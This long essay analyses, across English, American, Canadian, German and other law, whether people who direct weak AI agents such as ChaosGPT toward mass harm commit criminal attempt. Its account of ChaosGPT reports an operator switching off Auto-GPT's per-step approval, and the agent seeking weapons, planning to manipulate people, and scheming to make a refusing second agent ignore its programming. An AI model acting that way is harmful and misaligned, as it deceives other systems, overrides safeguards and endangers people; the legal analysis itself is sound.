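# Should directing incapable AI agents toward mass harm be treated as a criminal attempt?

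## The ChaosGPT experiment and the question it raised

In April 2023, an anonymous person started ChaosGPT, an AI program instructed to destroy humanity. It searched the web, drew up plans and produced a few messages for Twitter, but got no further and hurt nobody. Some people who watched it still thought that whoever started it should be prosecuted, and one suggested a charge of attempted terrorism. Criminal law punishes people who try to commit a crime and fail. It is less clear whether it should punish someone who gives a murderous goal to a machine that has no means of reaching it, because the law of attempts developed around guns, poisons and hired killers.

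An *AI agent* is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as web search, code, accounts or payments. An ordinary chatbot, by contrast, answers one message and waits for the next. The *operator* is the person who gives the agent its goal and sets it running.

### What the program did

ChaosGPT's operator made it by modifying Auto-GPT, a free program that was then very new. Auto-GPT runs a language model in a loop. The user types in a goal, the model writes a plan and splits it into smaller tasks, the program carries out one of them with a tool, and the result feeds into the next step. Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to 'Destroy Humanity'* (2023) reported that Auto-GPT can also save files as a kind of memory, start other AI models as assistants, and print a running explanation of each choice. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity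 with AI* identified the model inside ChaosGPT as OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Futurism took a list of four tools from the operator's video: web browsing, reading and writing files, communicating with other GPT agents, and running code.

A post on the discussion site Scanalyst, *ChaosGPT* (2023), reported that the human operator had supplied only the program's name, its description (“Destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI”) and five goals. The goals were, in order, to destroy humanity, rule the world, “cause chaos and destruction”, control people by manipulating them, and live forever.

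In the version that users shared in a thread titled *ChaosGPT* on OpenAI's developer forum, a sentence explaining the motive follows each goal. Under the third goal, for instance, the AI takes pleasure in chaos “for its own amusement or experimentation”. Readers of the thread reasonably compared it to a cartoon villain from *South Park*.

Auto-GPT normally asks its user for permission before each step, as the security company Gridinsoft explained in *Strange Enthusiasts Asked ChaosGPT to Destroy Humanity and Establish World Domination*. ChaosGPT's operator turned this off by choosing “continuous mode”. A warning then appeared, quoted in Republic World's *What is ChaosGPT, the evil twin of AutoGPT*, that the program might run forever or “carry out actions you would not usually authorize”, and that the user continued at their own risk. The operator typed “y”. A prosecutor could use that keystroke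 as decent evidence that the operator knew the agent might do things nobody had approved, but it is much weaker evidence that the operator wanted anyone to die.

Once running, the program printed that it needed to find the most destructive weapons available to humans. It planned to search Google for them, write an article on the results, and work the weapons into its long-term planning. The search led to a news article about the Tsar Bomba, the nuclear device that the Soviet Union tested in 1961. According to Vice, the program then proposed tweeting about the bomb to attract followers interested in such weapons. Later it started a second agent, also running on GPT-3.5, to research deadly weapons, but that agent replied that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT generated a scheme to deceive the second agent and instructed it to ignore its programming. This did not work, and ChaosGPT went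 back to Google. The video ends after about 25 minutes without further progress.

Unlike the other reports, The Decoder's mentioned that ChaosGPT, the only agent the public has ever wanted treated as an instrument of terrorism, produced output that called for staying within the law. According to that output, the program would need more power before it could have a weapon like the Tsar Bomba, and the best way to get that power was to manipulate people by legal means.

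The messages were crude. One was a question about what would happen if the program obtained a Tsar Bomba, and another described humans as destructive and selfish and included the words “we must eliminate them”. Know Your Meme (2023) dated both to 5 April 2023, the day the video appeared, and recorded that the account began trying to recruit internet personalities four days later. The account had 19 followers when Vice checked and 9,778 about a week later, most of whom presumably followed it for amusement. The four tools do not include a Twitter function, and the press reports do not explain whether the program posted by running code or the operator copied the text across. The answer would matter in court, because an operator who copied the text across would have published the messages personally.

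### The call for prosecution

The argument about punishment started on LessWrong, a discussion site where many people who worry about advanced AI write. In April 2023, a post there titled *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* listed ten predictions about programs like Auto-GPT. (An LLM is a large language model, and alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend.) The post called ChaosGPT's maker a “clever chucklehead” and the program “too stupid to get very far”, but warned that every better model would make such a program smarter.

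A commenter named JanPro held that trying to create even a weak agent with this goal should be clearly out of bounds, and added, “I feel that I want the author to be prosecuted.” JanPro gave two different reasons. The first was that the act itself was “extremely unethical” and perhaps attempted terrorism. The second was that people were starting to joke about telling an AI to hurt them and laughing when it fails, and the same joke would go badly wrong with a system able to do real damage. The second reason is a worry about future operators with better agents. It may well be sound, but a court that acted on it would be punishing one person mainly to change the habits of others, and that needs evidence that punishment does change such habits.

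One commenter replying to JanPro under *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* said no new law was needed. The commenter was “almost certain this is already criminal, to the extent it's actually dangerous”, and compared running the agent to rolling a boulder down a hill, which is manslaughter if it kills someone and reckless endangerment if it could have hurt someone but did not. The comparison is a good one, but it helps JanPro less than it seems to, because reckless endangerment, an offence in many American states, depends on a real risk of death or serious injury. If ChaosGPT could not hurt anyone, running it was not reckless endangerment. The commenter still had mixed feelings, because the demonstration had done more than any argument to make the danger of AI vivid, and because nobody can tell in advance when a dumb program will hit on a clever idea by accident.

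Another commenter doubted that the goal made much difference to the danger. They argued that nobody yet knows how to make a powerful agent reliably do what its operator asks, so a far smarter ChaosGPT that killed everyone would do so for the same reason as any other out-of-control agent, and the instruction to “destroy humanity” would be almost incidental. Someone else in the thread said that ChaosGPT is exactly as dangerous as Auto-GPT with a request to make cookies. A commenter disagreed, replying that ChaosGPT was following the intent of the person who started it, at least initially, and that developers already had some ability to steer their models, so a capable version would kill people because killing was its goal.

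The cookie argument has some force for a powerful agent that ignores its instructions, but ChaosGPT was nearly the opposite. It followed instructions fairly well but lacked the ability to carry them out. It looked up nuclear weapons because its operator had told it to destroy humanity, and it would presumably have looked up recipes if asked for cookies. The argument also doesn't change the operator's state of mind, since a person can want everyone dead and still pick a useless tool. Even the commenter who thought the goal incidental agreed that the stunt set a horrible precedent and that the law should punish such things in future, once agents reliably follow instructions.

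Not everybody agreed that the agent was harmless. A user in the OpenAI forum thread *ChaosGPT* wanted it shut down at once, arguing that there was a chance, however small, that a program able to run its own code could break into a country's nuclear weapons. Another user answered that critical systems have passwords, that the program had no advantage over an ordinary hacker, and that it was closer to a troll bot. The second user was right about ChaosGPT. Whether the same is true of a present-day agent has to be measured, and this report discusses capability tests later.

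### Guilty acts, guilty minds and crimes that fail

Most serious crimes have two parts, a guilty act (*actus reus*) and a guilty mind (*mens rea*), and a conviction normally needs both. A man who spends years wishing his neighbour dead has committed no crime, and neither has a careful driver who kills the neighbour in an unavoidable accident.

An *attempt* is the offence of trying to commit a crime, with intent and enough conduct, whether or not the crime is completed. It is one of the *inchoate offences*, which people commit before or without the final harm. Others include conspiracy, an agreement to commit a crime, and solicitation, asking or urging another person to commit one. Because the harm may never occur, the case depends more on the accused's state of mind than it does for a completed crime. Countries differ in how much conduct and what kind of intent they require.

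For a charge of attempt, what the operator was trying to do must also be a crime. Only the first goal on ChaosGPT's list, destroying humanity, plainly meets that test, because it means killing people, so the charge would have to rest almost entirely on that goal. "Cause chaos and destruction" might cover criminal damage, or it might be too vague to cover any particular offence. Seeking global dominance or immortality is not an offence in itself, and manipulation is often legal.

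The law treats different kinds of failed crime differently. A woman who fires at her husband and misses only because he bends down to tie his shoe is guilty of attempted murder. If she instead sticks pins into a doll, sincerely expecting him to die, she has the same wish and has acted on it, but her method could never kill anyone. Lawyers call this *inherent impossibility*. The wider term *impossibility* covers any argument that an accused person is not guilty of an attempt because the crime could not have succeeded. A traveller who hides a cheese from customs officers, in the false belief that the law bans it, is in a different position. He gets the cheese through as planned, but he has not attempted a crime because bringing it in is not an offence.

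Many harder examples fall between the missed shot and the doll, such as the poisoner who stirs in sugar from a jar she believes to hold arsenic. Operators of incapable agents also fall there. An *incapable agent* is one that could not have achieved the harmful goal with the abilities and tools it had at the time. Such an agent resembles the doll in one respect, since no number of Google searches by GPT-3.5 was going to end the human species. But pins in a doll will never kill anyone, whereas AI agents improve, and an operator may have no good way to tell a harmless version from a dangerous one. That makes the agent more like a gun that somebody forgot to load. Neither comparison settles the question, and the statutes and rulings on impossible means disagree about much older examples.

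They divide roughly as the commenters in the LessWrong thread did. A *belief-based rule* judges an attempt by the facts as the accused believed them to be, so the agent's weakness does not excuse an operator who thought it could kill. A *danger-based rule* punishes an attempt only if the conduct carried some real or apparent danger. The commenter who wrote about the boulder was arguing for something like a danger-based rule. JanPro wanted a prosecution even for a weak agent, which requires a belief-based rule and an operator who intended the harm.

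### Five cases

ChaosGPT alone is a poor test of these rules because nobody has established what its operator wanted. This report therefore compares five hypothetical operators. Each gives an agent the same goal, “destroy humanity”, and each agent is incapable in the sense just defined. The cases differ only in the operator's intent, the agent's tools and whether the operator has a partner.

1. The joker gives the agent ChaosGPT's tools, films the run and posts the video. He expects the agent to fail, and the failure is the joke.
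2. The tester uses the same tools and the same words, but to study agents. She wants to know whether the model refuses, what it plans and where it gets stuck, and she keeps a record of the results.
3. The earnest operator with a text-only agent wants people to die and believes the agent may bring it about. The agent can only write. It fills a folder with plans, and nothing leaves the computer.
4. The earnest operator whose agent acts in the world has the same wish and the same belief, and has given the agent a payment card and an email account. It orders equipment and writes to suppliers and strangers. The orders come to nothing, nobody who answers is any use, and the project dies there.
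5. The pair who plan together are two people who both want the deaths and agree to pursue them. They choose the goal jointly and divide the work of running the agent, which can only write text.

The pair have a text-only agent so that they differ from the operator in the third case only in acting together. The joker and the tester likewise differ only in purpose, and a stranger who read the logs of their two runs might not be able to tell them apart.

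ChaosGPT's operator was most likely joking. The villain's description, the YouTube channel and the program's public statements about its evil plans all suggest this, and one LessWrong commenter thought the author looked like “somebody trying to maximize entertainment, not a working product”. But this is an inference from style. An operator who truly wanted everyone dead could have typed the same five goals and pressed the same key, and the program would still have looked up the Tsar Bomba.

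## Statutes and rulings on intent and the first punishable step

A prosecutor who charged ChaosGPT's operator with attempted murder would first have to prove that the operator intended to kill and did enough towards killing for it to count as an attempt. The question of whether the agent could have worked would come after that. In most attempt cases, the conduct is clear and the intent is uncertain. For example, police who find a man outside a bank with a mask in his bag have to work out what he wanted to do. An AI agent's log begins with a written goal to kill, so the conduct seems harder to prove sufficient, since it may consist of a paragraph of text and one keystroke.

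### The intent to kill

In England, a person who intends only to cause serious injury is guilty of murder if the victim dies, but attempted murder requires an intent to kill. The Court of Criminal Appeal stated the rule for attempts in *R v Whybrow* (1951), in which a husband had wired a soap dish to give his wife an electric shock in the bath. The trial judge had told the jury that an intent to cause serious injury was enough. The appeal judges held that this was wrong, but they thought the evidence was strong enough to let the conviction stand. Most American states also require an intent to kill for attempted murder, including states whose murder statutes cover deaths from extreme recklessness.

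Recklessness, meaning knowingly running an unjustified risk, is therefore not enough for an attempt in England and Wales. The Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors, *Inchoate offences*, gives the example of criminal damage, which a person can commit recklessly but can attempt only by meaning to do the damage. If the joker privately thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that his agent will do something terrible and runs it anyway, he is not guilty of attempted murder in England. He would be closer to guilt in Germany, where courts accept *conditional intent*, the state of mind of a person who sees death as a real possibility and accepts it. A joker who trusts that nothing will happen does not have conditional intent.

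A wish is not an intent either. People intend a result when they act in order to bring it about, and somebody who types “destroy humanity” after a bad day at work may be doing nothing of the kind. (American judges faced a similar question about violent fantasies between people in *United States v. Valle*.)

A person can intend a result they don't expect to achieve, as long as they are trying to achieve it. The Model Penal Code, a template that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many states have partly copied, defines purpose as having a result as one's conscious object, with no minimum odds. A sniper who fires from an absurd distance intends to kill if that is why he fires. But someone who buys a lottery ticket knowing that the draw took place yesterday must be doing it for some reason other than winning. So an operator who earnestly tries to cause harm can have the intent even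 if he thinks the agent has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding, while a joker who types the same words but is sure the agent will fail cannot.

A low chance of success is still relevant evidence of whether a defendant intended the harm. In *Smallwood v. State* (1996), Maryland's highest court reversed the attempted-murder convictions of a man with HIV who had raped three women. The court held that death was not a probable enough result of the exposure to show, without other evidence, that he had meant to kill. An operator's defence lawyer would make the same argument about GPT-3.5, and it would be stronger for a programmer who knew how weak the agent was than for someone who had just read that AI was about to take over the world.

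### Telling the earnest operator from the joker

The closest thing to a ruling on the joker's defence is *The Queen v Michael Anthony Stone* (2011). In November 2006 Stone, a loyalist, walked into Northern Ireland's parliament buildings with explosives, including nail bombs, as well as knives, an axe and a replica pistol, and lit a fuse on a bag. At his trial for attempting to murder the politicians Gerry Adams and Martin McGuinness, he said that he had been making performance art and that the nails, for instance, symbolised "nailing the truth". The Court of Appeal in Northern Ireland upheld his convictions.

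Two parts of the evidence bear on AI operators. The first is that Stone's props worked. He said he had taped over the ends of the fuses, the gas canister was empty and the bag held only heating oil, but experts found exposed fuses, a half-full canister and petrol. The second is that he had posted letters to two newspapers announcing that he meant to kill both men. He claimed the letters were there to add drama. The judges pointed out that the letters could not have added to a performance, because they would arrive the next morning, when everybody would already know, if his account were true, that nobody had planned to kill anyone.

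The tools an operator gives an agent are also evidence of intent. A search function and an empty folder are enough for a funny video, but a funded payment card is an odd thing to give an agent that is meant to fail. Publicity is weaker evidence of a joke than it looks, because Stone sought it too and had told a journalist some weeks earlier that he was planning “an art thing”. The timing of the publicity matters more, because a joker needs an audience to see the agent fail, while an operator who intends harm has good reason to keep quiet until the run is over.

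American courts give particular weight to payment. CALI's *Inchoate Offenses*, a chapter of a law-school casebook, reprints *United States v. Mandujano* (1974), in which a man in a San Antonio bar took $650 from an undercover officer to fetch an ounce of heroin, came back an hour later without any, and returned the cash. The jury was not convinced that he had phoned around for a supplier, but it accepted that he had asked for and taken the money, and the appeal court thought that the payment alone could show a firm intent. He was sentenced to fifteen years, and the prosecution did not have to prove that his supplier existed. In *State v. Molasky* (1989), also in the chapter, Missouri judges reversed a conviction for attempted murder because the defendant had only talked. They said that acts such as handing over money, a weapon or a photograph of the victim would have shown he was serious.

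Persistence is also evidence of intent. Somebody who gets a refusal, rewrites the prompt, switches to a less cautious model and tries again the next day is probably not joking. But the tester does the same things as part of her job. Concealment is similarly weak evidence, since plenty of honest people use a false name online or delete their chats. The tester's best evidence would be something she wrote before the run, such as a research plan or a message to a colleague, because anybody can claim to have been doing research once the police arrive.

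A jury's impression of the defendant may be an unreliable basis for deciding these questions. CALI summarises experiments in which the law professor Avani Mehta Sood (2019) asked people to act as jurors in attempt cases that differed in whether the defendant was Muslim or Christian. They tended to judge the Muslim defendant more harshly, even when the story suggested that he was innocent. The participants were not real jurors, but a prompt that could be a joke or a plan leaves jurors a lot of room to guess at intent in the same way.

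### Where preparation ends

Judges have tried for more than a century to say when preparation turns into attempt. One of the best of them, Learned Hand, concluded in 1950 that there was “no definite line”. Section 5.01(1) of the Model Penal Code has three limbs, and a person who acts with the required state of mind is guilty under any of them:

- (a) The person does what would be a crime if the circumstances were as they believe. A smuggler who carries soap powder, thinking it is heroin, is an example.
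- (b) Where the crime depends on a result, such as a death, the person does something with the purpose of causing that result, or “with the belief that it will cause such result without further conduct”.
- (c) The person does something that, in the circumstances as they believe them to be, is a *substantial step* in a course of conduct planned to end in the crime.

A substantial step must also be "strongly corroborative" of the criminal purpose, meaning that the act itself must support the claim that the person was serious. The Code lists examples that a jury may accept, including lying in wait for the victim, scouting the place, and possessing materials specially designed for the crime. Most American jurisdictions now use the phrase "substantial step". The drafters wanted it to cover earlier stages of preparation than the old tests did, although Sood found that ordinary people read it more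 narrowly than the older phrase "dangerous proximity".

For the earnest operator with a text-only agent, limb (c) is a close call. Typing a goal closely resembles the talk that was not enough in *Molasky*. A prosecutor could answer that setting up an agent is more than talking, and that an agent built around the goal of killing everyone is material specially designed for the crime. The second argument is stronger for custom software than for Auto-GPT, a general-purpose program with a few sentences about harm added to its settings. The case is much stronger against an operator whose agent acts in the world, because handing over a funded card and an email account is the kind of act the *Molasky* judges were looking for.

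English law is narrower. Section 1(1) of the Criminal Attempts Act 1981 requires an intent to commit the offence and an act that is "more than merely preparatory" to committing it. The appeal courts have given those words their ordinary meaning.

In *R v Gullefer* (1990), a man bet £18 on a greyhound, saw it losing, and climbed onto the track waving his arms so that the stewards would cancel the race and he could reclaim his stake. The court held that he had not yet begun to steal, since he still had to go to the bookmaker and ask for the money. In *R v Geddes* (1996), a man entered a school with a large knife, rope and masking tape and waited in a lavatory cubicle. The judges accepted that his intention was clear, but they quashed his conviction for attempted false imprisonment because he had not approached any pupil and so had not gone beyond preparation. In *Regina v Campbell (Tony)* (1991),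 which concerned a would-be robber walking towards a post office, Lord Justice Watkins similarly said that a person who has not even reached the place where he could commit the offence is very unlikely to have attempted it.

*R v Jones* (1990) is on the other side. Jones bought a shotgun, sawed off the barrel, loaded it, got into his rival's car and pointed the gun at him. His lawyer argued that he still had to release the safety catch, put his finger on the trigger and pull it. The court held that buying, shortening and loading the gun were preparation, but that a jury could find an attempt once he was in the car and aiming it. The court in Stone's appeal likewise said English law has no "last act" test. It held that lighting the fuse was part of carrying out his plan, even though Adams and McGuinness were at least 40 metres away and he still had to get to them.

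By these standards, a prompt falls far short of an attempt. ChaosGPT's operator had no victim in reach, no weapon and no particular method in mind, and the written goal does not make up for their absence. A New Zealand court, quoted in an update to a criminal law textbook (Oxford University Press, 2018), held that clear intent does not turn preparation into an attempt, though knowing the plan makes it easier to tell which of the two an act is. In ChaosGPT's case, knowing the plan mostly confirms how much of it remained to be done.

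### Starting the agent as the last act

A better argument for the prosecution is that ChaosGPT's operator had chosen continuous mode, and so had nothing left to do once the program was running. Many courts used to ask whether the accused had done the last act needed for the crime, and CALI notes that most of them treated proof of a last act as sufficient for an attempt, though not necessary. Somebody who sets a time bomb and goes home has attempted murder, even though the explosion is hours away and much could still go wrong. On this view, starting the agent is also a last act, even if any harm would come much later.

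Limb (b) of the Model Penal Code suits the argument well because it depends on whether the accused acted to cause the killing and thought their own part was done, not on how near the killing was. The software's approval setting therefore matters. If Auto-GPT had stopped for permission before every step, as it normally does, the operator would have had to keep approving steps, and each approval would have been further conduct. An operator who has to top up the account or copy the agent's messages into Twitter by hand also has further conduct to perform.

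The operator's beliefs about the agent also matter. If the earnest operator with the text-only agent knows that it can only fill a folder with plans, he knows that somebody still has to carry them out, so he has not done his last act. If he wrongly believes that it can act in the world and start killing people, limb (b) covers him, even though nothing has left his computer. This result is awkward, because the operator who misunderstands the software is the one who is guilty. Not every state that uses the substantial-step wording copied limb (b). Illinois and Washington, for example, define attempt by the substantial step alone.

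The main objection to the fuse comparison is that a lit fuse leads directly to the explosion, while an agent may start with preparatory steps. ChaosGPT began by searching Google. In the fourth case the agent orders equipment and writes to suppliers, which would plainly be preparation if the operator had done it himself. Geddes had bought rope and a knife and entered the school, and that was still preparation. It would be strange if having a machine buy the equipment turned preparation into attempted murder. I expect this objection would succeed in an English court, but a court in a state with limb (b) could well reach the opposite result on identical facts.

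German law has come closest to addressing the problem directly. Under section 22 of the German Criminal Code, an attempt begins when a person takes a step that, as they picture the crime, leads immediately to committing it. German courts have applied this test to offenders who use a *human instrument*, a person who carries out the act without knowing what it is. In 1982 the Federal Court of Justice, the country's highest criminal court, ruled on the case of a man who gave two others a bottle of hydrochloric acid and told them it was a sleeping drug to use on someone they were going to rob. They noticed the smell and gave up. The court still held him guilty of attempted murder, because he had finished instructing them and released them from his control, expecting them to act immediately.

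At first sight this matches the last-act argument, since the operator instructs the agent, releases it and waits. The same court was more cautious in 1997, when it ruled on a Bavarian pharmacist who had left out a bottle of poisoned schnapps in case the burglars who had helped themselves to his drinks came back. It held that if an offender thinks it merely possible that a victim will turn up, the attempt begins only when one does and is about to drink. An operator who thinks an agent may eventually kill people is more like the pharmacist than the man with the acid. Applying either ruling to software is guesswork, but the later one suggests that releasing the agent would not be enough in Germany unless the operator expected it to start harming someone almost immediately.

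Whether an operator who changes their mind and shuts the agent down has a defence also depends on the jurisdiction. Under section 5.01(4) of the Model Penal Code, giving up completely and voluntarily is a defence to a charge under limb (b) or (c). The defence does not cover someone who gives up because the crime has turned out to be harder than it seemed, so it probably does not cover an operator who quits because the agent is incapable. English law has no such defence. According to the Crown Prosecution Service, it is too late to withdraw once the accused has passed the preparatory stage.

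### Innocent agent or tool

Directing an AI agent can be compared to hiring a killer, which some American courts have been very reluctant to treat as an attempt. In South Dakota, Rocco Disanto arranged for a contract killer, who was actually an undercover officer, to shoot his former fiancée and her new partner. Disanto gave him a photograph, showed him the house, pointed the woman out, and closed the deal with "It's a go". A jury convicted Disanto of attempted murder, but the state's supreme court reversed the conviction in 2004. According to CALI, the majority held that asking somebody to kill is only preparation, because the crime still needs an act by the person asked. Idaho judges had ruled the same way in *State v. Otto* (1981), where the defendant had paid his supposed killer $250. Justice Zinter, one of the dissenting judges in Disanto's case, thought the final order was decisive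 because the victim was in far more danger after it than before.

I think an order to GPT-3.5 could go beyond preparation even though Disanto's order to an apparently competent killer did not. His order was treated as preparation because another person still had to do the killing, and with software there is no such person. A model may refuse, as the second agent that ChaosGPT started did, but that obstacle is more like a jammed lock than a hired man who changes his mind. A prosecutor in South Dakota might therefore prefer to describe the agent as a machine, because the more it resembles a hired man, the more the prompt resembles solicitation, which is a separate offence.

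An *innocent agent*, a person without guilt whom an offender uses to commit a crime, is an intermediate case between the hired killer and the gun. In an English case of 1840, *R v Michael*, a mother who wanted her baby dead gave a nurse a bottle of laudanum and said that it was medicine. The nurse left it on the mantelpiece, where a five-year-old found it and gave it to the baby. The judges held that the mother was guilty of murder, just as if she had given the dose herself, even though the child had given it instead of the nurse. *Innocent agency*, a guide to the federal criminal code from the Australian Attorney-General's Department, states the modern condition that the defendant must have procured the other person's conduct as their agent.

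Section 5.01(2)(g) of the Model Penal Code lists "soliciting an innocent agent to engage in conduct constituting an element of the crime" among the possible substantial steps. An AI agent has no guilty mind and does what the operator asks, so the phrase might seem to cover instructing one. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, suggests that if the law ever prosecuted AI agents, those acting on a user's criminal instructions might escape liability for the same reason innocent human agents do. He concludes that the user would be liable today as an accessory or for conspiracy, even if the AI or a hired helper did the final act. That conclusion is sound enough when the user has human accomplices, but when only software is involved, it is hard to see whose crime the user would be an accessory to or with whom he would have conspired.

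The wording of the Code also weighs against treating software as an innocent agent. Section 2.06, its general rule on committing crimes through others, refers to an innocent or irresponsible *person*, and courts have been reluctant to stretch such words. In August 2026 the federal appeals court for the western United States ruled on whether Perplexity, an AI company, had broken a computer-crime statute when its assistant visited Amazon on customers' behalf. The court found that the assistant “is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes” (quoted in McCarthy 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*), and that the customers were the ones using Amazon's computers. The judges limited their ruling to “access” under that statute, and it was a civil case about shopping, so it does not bind courts in murder trials. It is still a recent appellate ruling on who the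 law treats as performing an agent's actions.

Calling the agent a tool does not excuse the operator. Hörnle, in *The Challenges of Human–Robot Interaction for Substantive Criminal Law*, argues that when someone uses a machine to commit a crime, it makes no difference whether the machine is a gun or an automated weapon with some intelligence of its own. internetcases' *When the machine gets you in trouble*, a lawyer's commentary on the Amazon ruling, ties the user to the software's conduct through the goal, which the user supplies even when the software works out how to reach it. Most writing on AI and criminal liability addresses the opposite situation, in which an agent does harm that nobody wanted. A commentary on Mondaq, for example, gives the hypothetical case of a hospital's billing agent that starts to defraud the government despite instructions to obey the law. That problem does not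 arise when an operator types “destroy humanity” and means it, because he wants the harm.

Section 5.01(2)(g) therefore probably adds little, and the operator's use of the agent has to qualify under limb (b) or as an ordinary substantial step. An agent that recruits people might be an exception. Krook describes RentAHuman, a website where AI agents hire humans for errands, and imagines an agent that divides a terrorist attack into harmless-looking jobs, such as buying fertiliser and renting storage space, and gives each to somebody who knows nothing of the others. Those people would be innocent agents, but buying fertiliser is not an element of murder. Section 5.01(2)(g) would apply only if the agent asked one of them to carry out the act meant to kill, such as delivering the bomb, and in the fourth case the agent never gets that far.

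## Statutes and rulings on means that could never work

Even if a jury accepts that an operator meant to kill and went beyond preparation, his lawyer can argue that GPT-3.5 with a web browser could never have killed anybody. That argument would almost certainly fail in England and Canada. It would probably succeed in Italy, although the judge could still put the acquitted man under supervision. American states differ on this, and German judges can convict and then waive the sentence.

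### England, Canada and Australia

The argument had some success in England in the 1970s. In *Haughton v Smith* (1973), police officers intercepted a van of stolen meat and let it drive on to catch Roger Smith taking delivery. The prosecution conceded that the meat had returned to lawful custody by then, so legally it was no longer stolen. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, held that Smith could not be guilty of attempting to handle stolen goods. On the same reasoning, a thief who reached into an empty pocket had not attempted to steal.

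Even then, people could be guilty of an attempt if they failed because their tools were too weak. Lord Hailsham, one of the judges, adopted a New Zealand judge's list of the ways a crime can fail. Under that list, a burglar whose crowbar is too weak for the window is guilty of an attempt. An operator with an incapable agent is more like that burglar than like Smith.

Parliament then replaced the judges' rules with the Criminal Attempts Act 1981. Under section 1(2), a person can be guilty of an attempt “even though the facts are such that the commission of the offence is impossible”. Under section 1(3), the court must treat a person as having criminal intent if his intention would have been criminal had the facts been “as he believed them to be”. Both subsections are still in force.

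The House of Lords took two cases to apply them correctly. In *Anderton v Ryan* (1985), a woman had bought a cheap video recorder that she thought was stolen, but the judges had to assume it was not. The majority acquitted her because buying a recorder is an "objectively innocent" act. In *Regina v Shivpuri* (1986), a man had agreed, for £1,000, to receive a suitcase of drugs from India and pass the packages on. He confessed to customs officers, but a laboratory later found that the powder was snuff or something similar. The Lords upheld his convictions and overruled their earlier decision.

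Lord Bridge had written one of the two majority opinions in *Anderton v Ryan*, but he now said that he could find no clear principle in it. He reasoned that every failed attempt is objectively innocent, because no completed crime has resulted from it. He gave the example of a man who plunges a knife into a bolster in a bed. The man has attempted murder if he thinks the bolster is his enemy, but not if he knows what it is. The same difference in intent separates someone who directs an incapable AI agent toward mass harm in earnest from someone who does so as a joke.

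Lord Hailsham would have convicted Shivpuri by asking what he intended, whether that was an offence, and whether he had done something more than preparatory. Someone who sincerely directs an incapable AI agent toward mass harm would probably be acquitted on the third question, as *Geddes* suggests, but none of the three depends on how good the software is.

The Law Commission, the official body whose report preceded the Act, knew that such a broad rule would cover some absurd cases, such as a man who "steals" his own umbrella. It thought nobody would bother to prosecute them, but the police later prosecuted Mrs Ryan. The Act has no exception for magic, so someone who sticks pins in a doll, sincerely intending to kill, is in theory guilty of attempted murder. The Crown Prosecution Service tells prosecutors that impossibility prevents liability only when it comes from a mistake about the law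 itself, as with the traveller who smuggles cheese in the mistaken belief that it is banned.

Canada's rule is just as broad. Under section 24(1) of its *Criminal Code* (1985), a person who acts on a criminal intent is guilty of an attempt "whether or not it was possible under the circumstances to commit the offence". In the leading ruling, *United States v. Dynar* (1997), undercover American agents had asked Dynar to launder money that he wrongly believed came from crime. He fought extradition, arguing that he had done nothing criminal under Canadian law. An Ontario appeal court agreed, but the Supreme Court of Canada reversed that decision.

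The Supreme Court saw no difference between a pickpocket who finds an empty pocket and a man who takes his own umbrella believing it is someone else's, although lawyers had often put the two in separate categories. Each man means to take something that is not his and fails because of a fact outside his control. The court held that the only impossible attempts that are not criminal are “imaginary crimes”, such as bringing sugar into Canada in the mistaken belief that this is illegal.

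The ruling also holds that attempts using inadequate methods are crimes. The judges quoted a textbook by Eric Colvin that lists "inadequate means" as one form of impossibility, with the examples of shooting from too far away and giving too small a dose of poison. The court elsewhere described factually impossible attempts as ones that fail through "mere happenstance", and an operator's lawyer could argue that GPT-3.5 did not fail by chance, since it would have failed every time. That argument is unlikely to help the operator, because a dose of poison too small to kill would also fail every time.

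Australia's federal criminal code has the shortest rule of the three. Under section 11.1(4), a person may be guilty of an attempt even if “committing the offence attempted is impossible”. The code covers federal crimes, including terrorism, but an ordinary charge of attempted murder would normally fall under state law.

### The United States

Most American states also judge the accused by the facts as he believed them to be. Under New York's statute, which the Canadian judges quoted in *Dynar*, it is no defence that the crime was “factually or legally impossible of commission” if it would have been possible had the circumstances been as the accused believed.

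Many of the modern cases come from police stings. Yaffe's *Criminal Attempts* (2014) discusses one in which a man in an internet chatroom asked for sexual photographs from an adult police officer posing as a thirteen-year-old girl. The courts still convicted him. Stings are a poor guide to AI agents because the only thing wrong with the plan in a sting is the target. The man's method could have worked on a real child, but an operator cannot kill anyone with an incapable agent.

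The Model Penal Code's drafters conceded that someone who relies on black magic may not be dangerous. But they expected that a person whose inadequate method fails will probably see that it was futile and look for a better one. They also refused to excuse unreasonable mistakes, because people who make them may still be dangerous. They left the problem to the judge at sentencing. Under Section 5.05(2), if conduct was so unlikely to result in a crime that “neither such conduct nor the actor presents a public danger” serious enough for the usual grade of offence, the judge may sentence for a lesser crime or, in extreme cases, dismiss the prosecution.

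An operator who sincerely intends mass harm would struggle to use this section, because he has to show that both he and his conduct are harmless. The agent's bad plans may help him show that his conduct was harmless, but he wants to kill people and has acted on it. The drafters' worry that a person who fails will turn to better methods applies especially to him, because he only has to wait for a better model and reuse the same prompt, while a failed poisoner would have to learn some chemistry.

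The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *Recommendations for Chapter 3 of the Revised Criminal Code* (2017) surveyed American law and found that only three states had copied section 5.05(2): Arkansas, New Jersey and Pennsylvania. The Arkansas version, reproduced in PocketLaw's *Mitigation*, is a defence to the charge itself, so an operator who satisfied it would not be convicted.

A similar number of states ask whether the mistake was reasonable. Under Minnesota's statute *609.17 Attempts*, an impossible attempt is still a crime unless the impossibility “would have been clearly evident to a person of normal understanding”. The state's judges explained in *State v. Bird* (1979) that the drafters had deliberately abolished the defence of legal impossibility but kept the defence of inherent impossibility.

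Iowa's attempted murder statute covers a person who, intending to kill, does any act by which he expects to “set in motion a force or chain of events” that will cause death. Starting an AI agent in continuous mode fits this wording better than that of any other attempt statute discussed here. It is no defence in Iowa that the act could not have killed anyone, as long as the accused's expectations were not unreasonable given the facts he knew. But he must expect a death, so a man who thinks his agent has a one-in-a-million chance of killing anyone is probably not guilty there, although he could have the intent that the Model Penal Code requires.

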